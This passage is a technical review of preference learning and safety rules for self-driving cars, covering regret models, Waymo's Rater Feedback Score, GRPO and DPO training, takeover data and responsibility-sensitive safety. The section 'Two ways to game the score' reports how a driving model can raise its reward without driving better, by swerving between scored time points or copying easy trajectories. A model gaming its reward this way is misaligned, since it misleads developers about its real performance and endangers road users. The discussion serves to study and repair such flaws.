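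*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) starts from observations of other human drivers, so the passenger does not have to supply the demonstration. It then uses the passenger's preferences to tune the planner's parameters, so far in simulation.

### What people judge in a clip

The Bradley–Terry formula needs a reward for each clip, which researchers usually calculate by adding up the rewards earned during the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people don't judge clips by this sum. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first car has lost nothing yet, so its total is higher, but most people would surely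 prefer the second clip.

They propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = *V*(start) − (rewards during the clip + *V*(end))

where *V* is the most reward that a car could still earn from that point on. Suppose a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100. The speeding car could have avoided all loss at the start and is certain to lose 100 at the end, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The other car could do no better than a scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. Under the usual model, people would choose the speeding car 99.3% of the time. Under the regret model, they would almost never choose it.

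A wrong model of how people choose can produce a wrong reward. If the model adds up the rewards in each clip and the clips are equally long, the comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every step, because it cancels out. The constant still affects driving, since a car that loses a point every second learns to hurry to its destination, and one that gains a point every second learns to avoid arriving.

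Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short routes for a delivery van on a grid. Prediction error was 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.57 for regret, where guessing would score 0.69. The typical probability given to the route people chose was therefore about 54% with summed rewards and 57% with regret, a small gain. With enough preferences, both models led to near-optimal routes, but the regret model did so more often when there were few preferences. The regret model has its own weakness, because it assumes that people can recognise the best driving when they see it.

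Researchers can also change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and designing the question screen so that their answers fit a chosen preference model. This could help if people are unsure whether to judge a driver's decision or its lucky outcome. But the more the instructions define a good answer, the more the resulting reward reflects the views of whoever wrote them.

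### A clip is not a ride

Participants in the two-dimensional simulator saw small cars from above. They could not feel hard braking, and none of the features measured it. The natural remedy is to ask people during the ride. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) tried this with 22 people on a simulated highway. Their program prompted participants only when an answer was likely to improve the next action enough to justify the interruption. For example, when the car was caught behind a slower one, the question might be whether to brake or to change lanes and overtake.

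The method needed about eight questions. For participants who cared more about speed than lane, the car's average speed was within 8% of what they wanted, compared with 11% and 15% for two simpler ways of choosing questions. But the participants used a web page, so they could not feel the car brake. Myers and colleagues also assume that people answer immediately, which they acknowledge may be difficult in city traffic.

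Collisions are rare, and comparisons of uneventful driving don't affect the weight on them, because a feature with the same value in both trajectories cancels out of the formula. Sadigh responds that a program can invent scenes, including dilemmas that recordings hardly ever contain. People can then compare crashes with other outcomes, but their answers can't establish how bad a crash is. If a crash scores 10 points lower than a delay, the model predicts that people will avoid the crash 99.995% of the time. If it scores 10,000 points lower, the model predicts that they will essentially always avoid it. Telling the two apart would take tens of thousands of answers, and a single accidental answer could spoil the estimate.

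The difference matters a great deal when a car must choose between a delay and a one-in-ten-thousand risk of a collision. Having viewers compare small risks directly would help in principle, but they can't see a risk that small in a clip. Engineers will therefore have to set the penalty for a collision themselves or forbid certain risks outright.

### Whose preferences count

Katz and colleagues fitted a separate reward for each driver, which suits a passenger choosing a driving style. Pedestrians' preferences are not used to fit such a reward, so it accounts for their interests only if the designers include features such as distance.

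Pooling everyone's answers also hides disagreement between people. Suppose half the people choose to cross the line around the stopped truck 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. The pooled share is 50%, so the fitted reward scores crossing and waiting equally, although hardly anyone considers them equally good. With an 80–20 split, the planner picks the majority's choice every time, as it did at the stop sign.

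One response is to learn several rewards, or modes, and estimate what share of the answers comes from each. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* reports that pairwise comparisons can't do this when the answers aren't labelled by mode. For example, a car might wait, creep out for a better view, or cross at once. If half the people rank these options in that order and half in reverse, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone ranked them at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the divided group produces only two of the six possible orders, while random ranking produces all six equally often.

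*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this idea, with actively chosen questions. The method recovered several rewards from people with different preferences. The tasks were a simulated moon lander and a robot arm, so its value for driving remains untested.

Even after the modes are separated, someone has to decide which one the car should follow. Passengers could choose between a brisk and a gentle setting, but pedestrians can't choose how the cars around them drive. An ordinary pooled fit weights every answer equally, so if a company collects 9,000 answers from riders and 1,000 from pedestrians, the riders get nine times the influence, even where the pedestrians bear most of the risk.

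## Human ratings and preference training in current driving models

Trained raters, not riders or pedestrians, produced Waymo's public set of driving judgements by marking trajectories against a written list of faults. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo collected the ratings and turned them into the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which developers now use to rank and train driving models.

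### From a driving log to a rating

Most driving is uneventful, so Waymo first had to search its logs for difficult scenes. It used hand-written rules and a language model to sort scenes into 11 categories, including construction zones, vehicles cutting in and emergency vehicles. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search selected 6,888 miles (about 0.1%), and human reviewers then discarded 70% of the selection. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, some driven by people and the rest by Waymo's software.

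A labeller watches each segment, works out what the car should do, and marks the critical moment, which is the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has started to respond. A prediction model then generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds. Software groups these by speed, acceleration and lane changes and draws a varied sample, usually of fewer than 12. A rater picks three, at least one of which must be good driving, and scores each from 0 to 10. Raters cannot score a manoeuvre that the prediction model did not generate, even if it is sensible.

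Raters can play the recording forward to compare each trajectory with what other road users did next. This makes collisions easier to spot, but it also gives raters information a driver wouldn't have had at the time. The recorded road users also don't react to the imagined trajectory.

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. A fault in safety, legality or reaction time costs 2 points, while unnecessary braking or inefficient driving costs 1, and the deductions add up. Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane where the law forbids crossing the line. A rater might then score four trajectories like this:

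| Invented trajectory | Faults | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the truck | Efficiency (−1) | 9 |
| Brakes harder than necessary, then waits | Braking, efficiency (−2) | 8 |
| Crosses the line on an empty road | Legality (−2) | 8 |
| Crosses late, just in front of an oncoming car | Safety, reaction time, legality (−6) | 4 |

One illegal act lowers the rating as much as two minor faults, so the second and third trajectories tie. Another rater might see nothing inefficient about waiting for a truck and give the first trajectory a 10.

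The rubric counts both collisions and near misses as safety faults, with no separate deduction for a collision. A trajectory with a single safety fault would therefore score 8, although Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for safe and feasible driving. Raters may deduct extra points at their discretion when a trajectory has several faults, as one that ends in a crash often will, so scores for the worst driving depend largely on individual judgement.

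Waymo decided in advance how heavily to penalize an illegal act relative to needless braking, and apart from the discretionary points, the raters decide only whether a fault occurred. Calling the results human preferences is therefore a little misleading. The raters' judgments are still useful, because it is hard to write a formula that distinguishes a late reaction from a patient one.

### The Rater Feedback Score

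A model's trajectory rarely coincides with any of the three rated ones, so RFS measures how close it comes to them after 3 seconds and after 5. At each time, the error along the road and the error sideways each have a threshold. Let *m* be the larger of the two errors when each is divided by its threshold, and let *s* be the score that the rater gave. The model then earns

*s* × 0.1^max(*m* − 1, 0)

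This value equals *s* while both errors stay within their thresholds, then falls tenfold each time *m* increases by one. The calculation keeps the best result among the three rated trajectories, averages the values for 3 and 5 seconds, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

For example, suppose a model's trajectory is close to one that a rater scored 8 and far from the other two. At 3 seconds it is within the thresholds, so it scores 8. At 5 seconds its error is 1.5 times the threshold, so it scores 8 × 0.1^0.5, or about 2.53. Its RFS is the average, (8 + 2.53)/2, or about 5.3.

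The thresholds are loose in places. For a car that starts at 40 km/h or more, they allow a sideways error of 1 metre at 3 seconds and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. If a trajectory with a score of 10 passes a cyclist at the 5-second mark with 1.5 metres of clearance, a model could plan to drive 1.6 metres closer, hit the cyclist, and still score 10. The minimum score of 4 also hides differences among bad plans. A right turn scores 4 when all the rated trajectories turn left, and so does a perfect copy of a trajectory that a rater scored 1.

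Waymo accepts this roughness because it considers the alternatives worse for rare scenes. Average distance from the recorded drive penalises every other good manoeuvre, and a formula that counts collisions needs the position of each obstacle, which is hard to define for a flock of birds. Across 19 models that developers submitted, RFS and distance from the recorded drive were only mildly related, so they measure different things. The evidence that RFS measures driving quality is less direct. Xu and colleagues made changes that ought to improve a model's driving, such as adding cameras and training it on rare scenes, and its RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.39.

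### Training on the score

Developers can use RFS as the reward in reinforcement learning, commonly with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model proposes several trajectories for one scene. Each trajectory's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

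The division can give a trivial difference between two trajectories as much influence on the model as a serious one. Scores of 4 and 10 produce advantages of −1 and +1, and so do scores of 8.0 and 8.1. In *NORD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that standard GRPO raised a weak model's score on a hand-written driving metric only from 76.7 to 77.2, while GRPO without the division raised it to 85.6. A model they trained on Waymo's ratings, also without the division, scored 7.709 on the test scenes.

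The best-known comparison of rewards is between Poutine and AutoVLA, two models that take in images and text and write out a trajectory. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained Poutine to predict trajectories on 83 hours of Japanese driving and 11 hours of Waymo's. They then applied GRPO with RFS as the reward, using the 479 frames for which Waymo has released ratings, with three human scores per frame (1,437 in total). AutoVLA was also trained with GRPO, but its reward was closeness to the recorded drive. Poutine scored 7.986 on Waymo's hidden test and AutoVLA 7.556. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the measure of success, and they name the reward as the main reason Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning.

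The reward can explain only a small part of the gap between the final scores. Poutine led by 0.35 before it was trained on any ratings, with a score of 7.91, and the ratings added about 0.08. The two models also had different training data. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retrained AutoVLA with an RFS reward, which raised the model's score on held-out scenes by only 0.043. Poutine's lead may come more from its training captions, in which a larger language model explained why the recorded drivers drove as they did. Without these captions, Poutine scored 0.18 lower on the validation scenes before any reinforcement learning.

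Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, list the best published scores on the hidden test, including their own:

| System | RFS on the hidden test |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Q-adaptive guidance | 8.135 |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.079 |
| NTR (several models combined) | 8.046 |
| RAP | 8.043 |
| Poutine | 7.986 |

Alpamayo 1.5 writes out its reasoning before it plans a trajectory. Seo and Joa left the model unchanged and used 120 of the rated frames to train a small controller that sets how strongly the reasoning influences the plan. In a separate driving simulator, a controller of the same kind raised the number of scenes passed from 252 to 262 out of 300.

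All five systems score within 0.15 points of one another, on a scale where the smallest fault lowers the score by a whole point. The recorded drives score 8.13 on the validation scenes. Comparing the best system's score with this figure doesn't show that the system drives as well as the recorded drivers, because the hidden test uses different scenes and no system has to carry out its plan.

### Two ways to game the score

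Lu and colleagues, most of them at the carmaker Li Auto, identify two ways a model can raise its RFS in training without driving better. First, the score counts only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so a trajectory can swerve at 4 seconds, or at any time before 3, without lowering its score. Second, the score counts only the best match, so a model can learn to reproduce whichever highly rated trajectories are easiest to copy in its training scenes.

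Their repair for the first problem is to score the position at every second from 1 to 5. For the second, they replace the best match with a weighted sum over the rated trajectories:

Σ *w* × *s* × *d*

Here *s* is the rater's score and *d* is the factor by which distance reduces it. The weight *w* is proportional to exp(τ*s*), so higher-rated trajectories count for more, and τ sets how much more. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the model can't change them by moving its trajectory.

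Suppose the three ratings are 9, 6 and 3, the trajectories are far apart, and τ is 0.3. The weights are then about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.11. Under standard RFS, a model that copies the second-best trajectory receives 6 instead of 9, two-thirds of the best reward. Under the weighted sum, it receives 1.6 instead of 5.7, just over a quarter, which strengthens the incentive to match the best trajectory. However, when two rated trajectories are close together, a path between them can receive reward from both and score higher than a copy of the better one.

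Lu and colleagues trained on 338 of the rated scenes and tested on another 100:

| Reward used in training | Best RFS on held-out scenes |
|---|---|
| Standard RFS | 7.990 |
| Five time points, best match | 7.965 |
| Two time points, weighted sum (τ = 1) | 8.147 |
| Five time points, weighted sum (τ = 1) | 8.130 |
| Five time points, weighted sum (τ = 0.3) | 8.211 |

The extra time points seem not to help, but this test could hardly have detected a benefit because the held-out score was standard RFS, which uses only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds. Removing a swerve at 4 seconds, for example, would not have changed a trajectory's score. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because each is a model's highest score on the held-out scenes at any point in its training.

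Making the proposed trajectories more varied made at least as much difference. Models trained on one recorded trajectory per scene tend to propose near-copies of it, which get similar scores and leave GRPO little to learn from. Lu and colleagues made their model, DIAL, propose two trajectories for each of eight intentions, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. DIAL's score on the held-out scenes rose from 7.70 to 8.21. Versions that drew all 16 proposals from a single intention peaked at 7.99 or lower and then declined.

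In one of those versions, the score on the training scenes kept rising, reaching 8.16, while the score on held-out scenes fell. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking, another name for reward gaming. With only 338 training scenes, ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern.

### Training on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no numerical score. It starts from pairs of trajectories for the same observation *o*, one preferred (*y*⁺) and one rejected (*y*⁻), and adjusts the policy π to minimise a loss that Yang and colleagues give as

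−log σ(β [log(π(*y*⁺|*o*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*o*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*o*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*o*))])

Here π₀ is the policy before this stage of training, β sets the strength of the update, and σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with β log(π/π₀) as the reward. A trajectory's reward therefore measures how much more probable it is under π than under π₀, and developers don't have to fit a separate reward first.

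At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β at 1, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss also falls to 0.22 if the preferred trajectory becomes half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable. The loss can therefore improve while the policy becomes less likely to drive in the preferred way.

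A takeover seems to provide a natural preference pair, made up of what the software was about to do and what the driver did instead. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this idea, but the expert in its experiments is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program, rather than a person. PDM-Lite reads the exact state of the road from the simulator and takes control for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the model's. The method then treats the program's action as preferred and the model's most probable action as rejected.

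Liu and colleagues alternated imitation of the rule-based planner with SimPO, a variant of DPO that leaves out π₀. After four rounds, the model's driving score, which combines progress along the route with infractions, rose from 61.8 to 71.4, and the share of routes it completed successfully from 25% to 41%. In a single round, imitation alone brought the driving score to 63.6, preference training alone to 63.4, and both together to 65.9. The preference pairs therefore helped, but these results show that a network can learn from a rule-based planner and are not evidence about human preferences.

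Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CoReVLA*, did use a human driver. When their model crashed or got stuck in simulation, they replayed the scene to a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset, who could take over before the failure. They trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO, and it reached a driving score of 72.2 on the same benchmark and succeeded on 50% of routes. They argue that DPO avoids reward hacking because nobody has to design a reward. This does remove the risk of the model exploiting a badly written formula, but it can still learn the wrong behavior if the driver takes over at the wrong time.

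Drivers on real roads often take over at the wrong time. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Some drivers intervened too late, and others intervened when the car's plan was reasonable. About 36% of the problems in the logs concerned navigation, and a driver who takes over because the car is about to miss a turn hasn't judged its driving to be dangerous.

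Ren and colleagues therefore generated alternatives to the driver's response instead of treating it as the right answer. They moved each correction earlier in half-second steps, and added variations on the model's own plans because some of the shifted corrections ran off the road. They then trained a scorer to choose among these candidates, counting the recorded trajectory in the six seconds before a takeover as a bad example. In scenes reconstructed from real driving, the deployed model succeeded 70.9% of the time. Copying the recorded driving raised this to 75.3%, and the scorer's choices raised it to 81.6%. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) similarly argues that earlier methods leave the car with a small safety margin because they train only on what happens after a takeover.

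### Preferences without people

Many of the preferences in this research come from machines. Yang and colleagues describe six methods in their survey's section on preference training, and none of the descriptions mentions people comparing two trajectories. DriveDPO builds its pairs from rule-based safety scores and similarity to human driving. VL-DPO has a vision-language model choose, and TakeAD uses its rule-based expert. Drive My Way does use human input, in the form of people's driving habits and their spoken or written wishes.

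Human judgement is more common in methods that train on a score, but much of it comes from the same few hundred frames that Waymo's raters scored. Poutine, NORD, DIAL and the controller for Alpamayo 1.5 all learned from these frames. Yang and colleagues also mention DriveCritic, an evaluator trained on people's pairwise choices, and two projects that use bodily signals, including one that uses brain activity. A learned reward does not always draw on human judgement, however. IRL-VLA's reward model learns to reproduce EPDMS, a hand-written driving score.

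*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to produce preference labels. The model proposes trajectories, and a program keeps the quarter closest to the recorded human drive. The program computes a reward for each from its resemblance to human driving, collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. It labels trajectories with a reward above −0.6 "desirable" and those below −1.0 "undesirable". Because the reward is a sum of logarithms, a collision score near zero lowers the total by more than good progress can raise it.

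Labels like these are consistent and easy to produce, and an engineer can trace each one to its cause. But they can't capture unwritten trade-offs as people's judgements can. The choice of candidates further limits what the model learns, because only the quarter of trajectories closest to the recording get preference labels. If the recorded driver waited behind the stopped truck, a trajectory that goes around it may be too far from the recording to be included. The model then gets no label for going around, good or bad.

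## Responsibility-sensitive safety

A formula can also limit a car's driving directly, without being used to train a network first. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such formulas and called it responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They started from five rules that most drivers would accept:

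1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, even when the law is on your side.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The rules are an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No driver can guard against everything. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot escape if all the cars around it steer into it at once. Drivers therefore make assumptions about the worst that others are likely to do, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

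### The case against counting miles

Mobileye's researchers wanted a written model because they thought that driving experience could never prove a car safe enough. They put the rate for human drivers in the United States at one fatal accident per million hours, and assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer, or one per billion hours. At an average of 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even that distance would not be conclusive, because a car that causes one fatal accident per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of driving a billion hours without one. Any change to the planning software would also mean driving the full distance again. Waymo's 200 million miles are well above the 30 million driven in a million hours, but less than 1% of 30 billion.

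Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua did not think simulation could supply the safety evidence that road testing can't. A simulator may predict one planner's crash rate correctly and still be wrong about the next planner, which might confuse human drivers with odd behavior that nobody has modelled. Developers can also tune a car to pass a fixed list of test scenarios.

A formula, by contrast, can be checked against every command the software issues, however the software arrived at it, so the planner can be learned. After a fatal crash, investigators can work out whether the car kept to the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted the formulas to permit reasonably assertive driving. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust their speed would block traffic in most places.

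"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" assumes that self-driving cars should be a thousand times safer than human drivers. Its case against using miles driven to demonstrate safety is much weaker if the aim is to match human drivers. But the paper is right that crash counts provide little evidence about software that changes every few weeks.

### The following distance

The main formula gives the distance a car must keep from the one ahead. Suppose the follower is driving at speed *v* and the leader at speed *u* when the leader brakes at its maximum rate, *B*. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at its maximum rate, *a*, throughout that time and then brakes at only its guaranteed minimum rate, *b*.

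During the response time, the follower travels *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate *b* from speed *s* travels *s*²/(2*b*) before it stops, so the follower needs another (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*). The leader travels *u*²/(2*B*) before stopping, which gives the follower that much extra room. The minimum distance is therefore

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

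or zero if this comes out negative. The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. That is enough if *b* is smaller than *B*, because once the cars are moving at the same speed, the leader slows down faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is then smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. During its response time of 0.5 seconds, the follower accelerates at the maximum of 3 m/s², covering 10.4 metres and reaching 21.5 m/s. It then brakes at the minimum of 4 m/s² and stops after another 57.8 metres. The leader brakes at the maximum of 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The minimum safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

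Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. The last row uses example values from Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS.

| Assumptions, with both cars at 20 m/s | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 68 m |
| Response time 0.3 s, acceleration 2 m/s², braking 4 and 8 m/s² | 34 m |

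### Sideways distance and the proper response

The formula for sideways distance is similar. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways at a guaranteed rate, and it gives the gap they need to end up at least a small margin apart. Suppose the response time is 0.5 seconds, the sideways acceleration and braking are both 0.5 m/s², and the margin is 10 centimetres. Two cars driving straight ahead then need 35 centimetres between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.1 metres.

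A situation counts as dangerous only when two cars are too close both along the road and sideways. In normal traffic, one of these distances is often unsafe, because cars in neighbouring lanes may be level with each other and a follower has no sideways gap to its leader. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call what each car must do in a dangerous situation the proper response, and it depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards the one beside it, both must stop any sideways movement towards each other. If a follower gets too close to its leader, the follower may drive freely within its acceleration limit for ρ seconds, but must then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again. The leader may brake too, but no harder than *B*.

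This also precisely defines a reckless cut-in. With the first set of values in the table, a car that changes lanes 43 metres ahead of another at the same speed has done nothing wrong, and the car behind must maintain the distance from then on. If it changes lanes 30 metres ahead, it has cut in recklessly.

When another car does not respond properly, a car must brake or steer to prevent a collision if it can do so while still meeting its obligations to everyone else.

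For cars that meet head-on, the formula adds the two stopping distances and uses a higher braking rate for the car on the wrong side. Suppose the car that crosses a solid line to pass a stopped truck is moving at 5 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², while an oncoming car is moving at 14 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, they need about 56 metres between them. If the gap becomes smaller, both must brake to a stop. This avoids a collision, but neither car may then move forward, so the road is blocked until one of them reverses.

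None of the five rules covers lane markings. RSS can therefore rule out crossing the solid line when an oncoming car is too close, but another standard has to determine whether the car should respect the line and how long it should wait.

### Right of way and hidden road users

At a junction, one route has priority over the other. A car on the route without priority is at a safe distance if it can still stop before entering the junction, so a driver with priority need not slow down for every car approaching from the side. The same rule applies at traffic lights, where a green light gives priority. But priority doesn't entitle a driver to hit anyone, so a driver with a green light must still stop, if there is room, for a car that has run a red light and is stuck in the junction.

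Limited visibility is harder to handle, because a car that had to assume a vehicle might come from behind a building at any speed could never pull out. RSS therefore limits the speed that a driver must expect from a hidden road user, depending on the road and who has priority. A car pulling out must move slowly enough to be safe if a road user appears at any speed within that limit. Similarly, a car passing a parked bus may assume that nobody hidden by the bus will move into its path too quickly.

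A car may also assume that a hidden vehicle has behaved properly. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. The follower may be unable to stop or steer away. To guard against this on a highway at 30 m/s, a driver would need to stay at least 45 metres back, even with strong brakes and an instant response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this more than normal traffic allows, so the follower may assume that the leader would have slowed down for a stationary vehicle.

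Under these definitions, whoever failed to make the proper response is responsible for the collision. The case of the swerving leader is awkward because neither the follower nor the stationary vehicle did anything wrong, and the driver who did wasn't in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such a collision has no clear culprit.

Hasuo points out that clear rules about blame would help manufacturers, who risk unpredictable liability when nobody knows where an automated system's responsibility ends. But the rules come from a manufacturer, and a court could take a different view of reasonable care.

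### What the no-collision argument assumes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that no collisions can happen if every road user makes the proper response. Two cars at a safe distance have not collided. If the distance becomes unsafe, their proper responses prevent a collision until the distance is safe again or the cars stop approaching each other. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes unsafe, for as long as they drive.

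If only one car obeys RSS, the safety guarantee is much weaker. That car will not hit the car ahead, provided that the car ahead brakes no harder than *B* and does not roll backwards, but it can still be hit from behind or from the side. The guarantee also requires the RSS car to respond within ρ seconds, accelerate no faster than *a*, and brake at *b* or harder on the actual road surface. Hidden road users must stay within their assumed speeds.

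The proof also assumes that the car knows the positions and speeds of the other cars, so it does not cover a car that fails to see a truck. For perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer a statistical argument. Three separate sensing systems each decide whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. If each system misses a danger with probability *p*, and reports one that isn't there with probability *p*, the chance that the majority makes either mistake is at most 6*cp*², where *c* measures how far the systems fail together and is 1 if their failures are independent. If *p* is one in 100,000 hours and *c* is 1, the combined rate is 0.6 per billion hours, which meets the target. Engineers would then need to test each system for about 100,000 hours instead of a billion.

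If the systems fail together ten times as often as chance would predict, the rate rises to six per billion hours and misses the target. Joint failures are so rare that measuring *c* directly would take billions of hours of driving, which the scheme was meant to avoid. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on physical reasons for expecting independence. For example, bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. These are good reasons to expect *c* to be small, but they don't establish its value.

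### A machine-checked proof

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of the mathematics with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their model alternates between control and movement. If the distance is safe, each car may choose any acceleration within its limits, and if it is unsafe, the cars must make the proper response. The proof depends on showing that, at every moment, the follower would stop behind the leader if the follower braked at *b* and the leader at *B*. They proved that two cars never collide, whether they are driving in the same direction or towards each other.

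They also proved that the distances are the shortest possible. If a car starts even slightly closer, some permitted sequence of actions ends in a collision. Shortening an RSS distance without allowing collisions therefore requires changing an assumption.

Strauss and Mitsch then translated the model into Python code and derived a runtime monitor from it, software that checks driving against the model in real time. In one simulation, they gave the follower a faulty controller that kept accelerating for a step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the crash.

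The proof covers only movement along the road. Sideways movement is harder because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping first, and Strauss and Mitsch left it for future work. They also didn't model tyre friction, and their translation ignores the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. The rules for right of way and hidden road users still rely on the pen-and-paper arguments from 2017.

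### Who chooses the numbers

The proof works for any values that satisfy its conditions, so how the car drives depends on which values engineers choose. If they assume that the following car will brake at 4 m/s², cars travelling at 20 m/s need gaps of 43 metres, and about 1,500 cars, each 5 metres long, can pass a given point in a lane per hour. If they assume 6 m/s², with the other values unchanged, the gap falls to 24 metres and the flow rises to about 2,500 cars per hour. The larger value lets the road carry two-thirds more traffic, but a car with worn tyres may not be able to brake that hard.

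Merging is harder still, since a car needs a safe distance both ahead and behind. At 20 m/s, with a 43-metre gap at each end, it would have to find an opening of about 91 metres. Other drivers seldom leave that much room in heavy traffic.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and think that regulators should set the values. Regulators could choose different values for robots and people, or for dry roads and ice. These choices are easier to see in RSS than in a learned reward, where a similar choice may be spread over thousands of network parameters. But someone still has to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, which can't be derived mathematically.

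Researchers have also tried to get the values from recordings of human drivers. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which describes a planner based on an extended version of RSS, cites one calibration of the following and sideways distances on recordings from German highways, and another for vehicles that cut in. *SafeCast* (2025), a model that predicts the movements of other vehicles, estimates each vehicle's acceleration and braking limits from its recent driving to avoid excessive caution.

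These calibrations have the same weakness as rewards learned from demonstrations. Suppose drivers at 20 m/s typically leave 20 metres. With the other values unchanged, this gap is safe if followers brake at 6.7 m/s² or more, or if followers brake at only 4 m/s² but leaders never brake harder than about 4.2. The recorded gap is not enough to determine which assumption, if any, the drivers were making, and relying on the second could get somebody killed. Estimating braking limits from ordinary driving is also risky because few recordings contain an emergency stop. The hardest braking in them is therefore likely to be gentler than the car is capable of, and underestimating the leader's braking makes the required distance too short.

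### Ice, brakes and a better formula

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) is the most detailed technical examination of RSS. The aim was to test and improve RSS, and the research was funded by Intel, where Weast worked.

Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail when the follower has better brakes than the leader, because it compares only stopping points. For example, ignoring response time, a follower at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops after 56.25 metres, and a leader at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after 50 metres. The formula therefore requires a gap of 6.25 metres. But the follower gains 12.5 metres on the leader in the first 2.5 seconds, so it hits the leader before either car stops. The researchers add a second calculation for these cases and use whichever distance is longer. The machine-checked proof is unaffected because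 it assumes that the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's greatest braking.

Road conditions are a bigger problem, because braking depends on friction, slope and curvature as well as on the condition of the brakes and tyres. Even on the same road, the leader may brake hard on cleared tarmac while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s², and the leader at no more than 1 g, the follower needs 40.5 metres. If the follower is on ice and can manage only 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres. Always leaving enough room for ice would make a car impractical in summer, but a car that always assumed a dry road could not rely on the safety proof in winter.

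Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, such as a flat, dry highway at around 55 mph, and to prove a safe distance for the worst case within each. The car then has to recognise which set it is in. It can use indirect evidence to do this. For example, it can slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or when a ball rolls into the street and a child may follow. Engineers can start with a few very cautious sets and add less restrictive ones as they test them.

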